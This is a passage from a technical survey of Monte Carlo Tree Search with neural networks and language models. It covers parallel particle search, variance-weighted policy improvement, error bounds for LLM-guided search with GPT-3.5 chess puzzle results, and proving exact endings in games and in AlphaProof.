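Braun found in chess matches that AlphaZero's search loses strength when it runs many simulations in parallel. Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* by drawing each simulation's moves at random from an improved policy, so the simulations can run in parallel without coordinating.

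The first theorem covers a simple case. If the rules are exact and the leaf evaluations are independent and correct on average, *n* parallel simulations give an unbiased estimate of the improved policy's value, with variance that falls in proportion to 1/*n*. Neural networks break these conditions. A network gives the same position the same value every time, so two simulations that reach the same leaf provide no more information than one.

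The full method draws moves from a flatter policy so that fewer simulations coincide, and weights the simulations to correct for the change in policy. It merges the simulations that still coincide and counts the rest by their effective sample size, 1/Σ*w*², where *w* are the weights. Four simulations with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as about two. It also reduces the weight of a simulation whose last move turned out to be a blunder, so that an avoidable mistake does not lower the average at every node back to the root.

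In chess, Go, control problems and a puzzle game played by a language model, the method matched or beat the usual ways of running simulations in parallel with the same networks. In training on 9×9 Go, four parallel simulations per step beat a search with Gumbel AlphaZero's rule for the same number of positions. When the researchers cut the number of positions to a quarter to equalise the computation, the two performed about the same.

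The theorem about merging still assumes that errors at different positions are uncorrelated, which is false when the network misjudges a whole branch.

#### Towards Optimal Policy Improvement (October 2026)

Gumbel AlphaZero scales all its values by the visit count of the most visited move, so it trusts a move with one visit as much as a move with 49. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, give each move its own scale. The new policy is proportional to

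$$P_a \exp\left(\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_a^2}\cdot\frac{\hat{A}_a}{\beta}\right)$$

where Â<sub>*a*</sub> is the move's estimated advantage over the average move, σ<sub>*a*</sub>² is the variance of the error in that estimate, and τ and β are constants. In the search, the variance of a move's value estimate is proportional to 1/*n*<sub>*a*</sub>. With τ² = 0.04, an advantage of +0.3 counts as 0.24 if its variance is 0.01 and as only 0.06 if its variance is 0.16.

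This rule is the best choice under a model in which the errors are Gaussian and zero on average. Whatever the errors, the new policy is provably at least as good as the old one when judged by the estimated values. In a finite problem, repeated improvement converges to the best policy if the errors are independent and drawn anew in each round, with known variances that shrink to zero.

Gumbel AlphaZero, which uses the new rule, finished 108 Elo ahead of the standard version after equal training on 9×9 Go, averaged over five runs. Adding a network output that predicts the value of each move increased the lead to 277 Elo, equivalent to winning about 83 per cent of games. The same output made the standard version weaker. With fixed networks, the new rule was the strongest of those tested at every search budget in both 9×9 Go and chess.

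Oren and colleagues checked the errors in their own searches and found the Gaussian model reasonable. The model is unlikely to hold for positions like KataGo's rings, where the errors were in the same direction and persisted through nine rounds of training against attackers. The convergence theorem does not cover such persistent errors.

### Theorems that include the network's error

Another approach keeps the network's error as a separate term in the result. *Executable Agentic Memory for GUI Agent* (2026), about programs that operate software through its graphical interface, divides the error of a search with a learned value model into parts. More simulations reduce the sampling error. Two other parts, the noise in the values the model trained on and the model's failure to reproduce those values, shrink with more training data but not with a longer search.

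Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Play Games?*, proved a bound for a search in which a language model does both jobs of AlphaZero's networks. It proposes a short list of moves, and the search ignores all the others. It also evaluates positions at a fixed depth *H*. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error of the search's estimate is at most

$$\gamma^H \varepsilon_0 + \frac{\varepsilon_1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\tilde K}{\sqrt{N}}$$

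where ε<sub>0</sub> is the model's largest evaluation error, ε<sub>1</sub> measures what the search loses by ignoring moves, and *K̃* is the number of moves on the list. The first term is the leaf error from the analysis by Shah and colleagues, whose polynomial bonus the theorem also uses. Only the third is certain to vanish as the number of simulations *N* grows.

The bound is too loose for a search of practical length. With 20 moves and 50 simulations, the third term alone is 2.8, more than the difference in value between a win and a loss. The second term also grows without limit as the discount γ approaches 1, its natural value in chess. The experiments used a different bonus from the one in the theorem.

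Even so, the short lists worked well. Guo and colleagues tested them on the 100 highest-rated Lichess checkmate puzzles of each length. They used GPT-3.5 to propose moves and played every line to the end, so these tests needed no evaluations by the model.

| Moves to checkmate | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 without search | 10% | 15% | 5% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| MCTS on all moves, 10,000 simulations | 33% | 10% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
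| MCTS on GPT-3.5's moves, 50 simulations | 74% | 67% | 19% | 24% | 37% | 43% |

In full games of chess, where GPT-4 helped evaluate positions, the program scored 78 per cent against Stockfish at level 1 and 47 per cent at level 3. GPT-4 without search scored 35 and 5 per cent at those levels.

*Feedback-Based Tree Search for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) analyzes how errors from fitting the networks, sampling positions and the search itself combine over the rounds of a training loop. Without these errors, the loop would converge to the best policy in a finite problem, as exact policy iteration does.

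### Exact endings

A search removes the network's error wherever it can replace an estimate with an exact result. AlphaZero's search does this only when a simulation reaches a finished game, and even then it averages the result with earlier estimates. Marking positions as solved keeps exact results separate from estimates, and would also shorten the search of the D-chain. A program needs three rules to prove wins and losses.

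1. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
2. It is lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
3. It is drawn if the program has solved every move, none of them wins and at least one draws.

In Fu's tic-tac-toe trap, a program can prove that O's corner move loses by examining nine positions: one after X's winning reply, four after O's possible answers and four after X's winning moves. It can then drop the corner move immediately, whereas a search based on averages needs extra visits to outweigh its earlier estimates.

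A bad network can delay these proofs by sending simulations elsewhere, but it cannot make the search mark a lost position as won. Winands, Björnsson and Saito introduced this kind of marking to MCTS in 2008 in the board game Lines of Action, where their program scored 65 per cent against the same program without it. Czech and colleagues included a version in their AlphaZero-style chess search.

The amount of search a proof needs depends on how many replies the defender has. To prove a checkmate in five moves, the program needs only one good attacking move each turn but has to answer every defence. With three legal replies each time, there are 81 lines to search, and with 30 there are 810,000. Marking therefore helps most in forcing sequences, where each check leaves few replies.

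With endgame tablebases, a chess program can look up the true result at every leaf with seven pieces or fewer and pass it up the tree by marking. This would remove the mistakes that Leela's search still made in four-piece endgames. But most middlegame searches do not reach such positions on every line, so they still depend on the network.

Full-sized Go has no such tables, and its games end long after the decisive fights. When an opponent captures a ring of KataGo's stones, the game is still too far from its end for the search to reach a finished result, so marking solved positions would not have helped.

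Mathematical proof suits exact endings better than games do. In AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, a network proposes the next proof step, and the proof checker Lean either rejects it or returns the goals still to be proved. A goal is proved once some step leads only to proved goals, the same logic used to mark a game position as won. The search succeeds only when Lean has accepted every step of the proof.

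A bad network can slow AlphaProof down or stop it from finding a proof, but it cannot make a false proof pass. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. It needed up to three days, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. A chess program has to move before its clock runs out, so it must act on its estimates even when it has proved nothing.

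The guarantee covers only the formal statement. For the Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. If a translation is wrong, the result is a correct proof of a different theorem.
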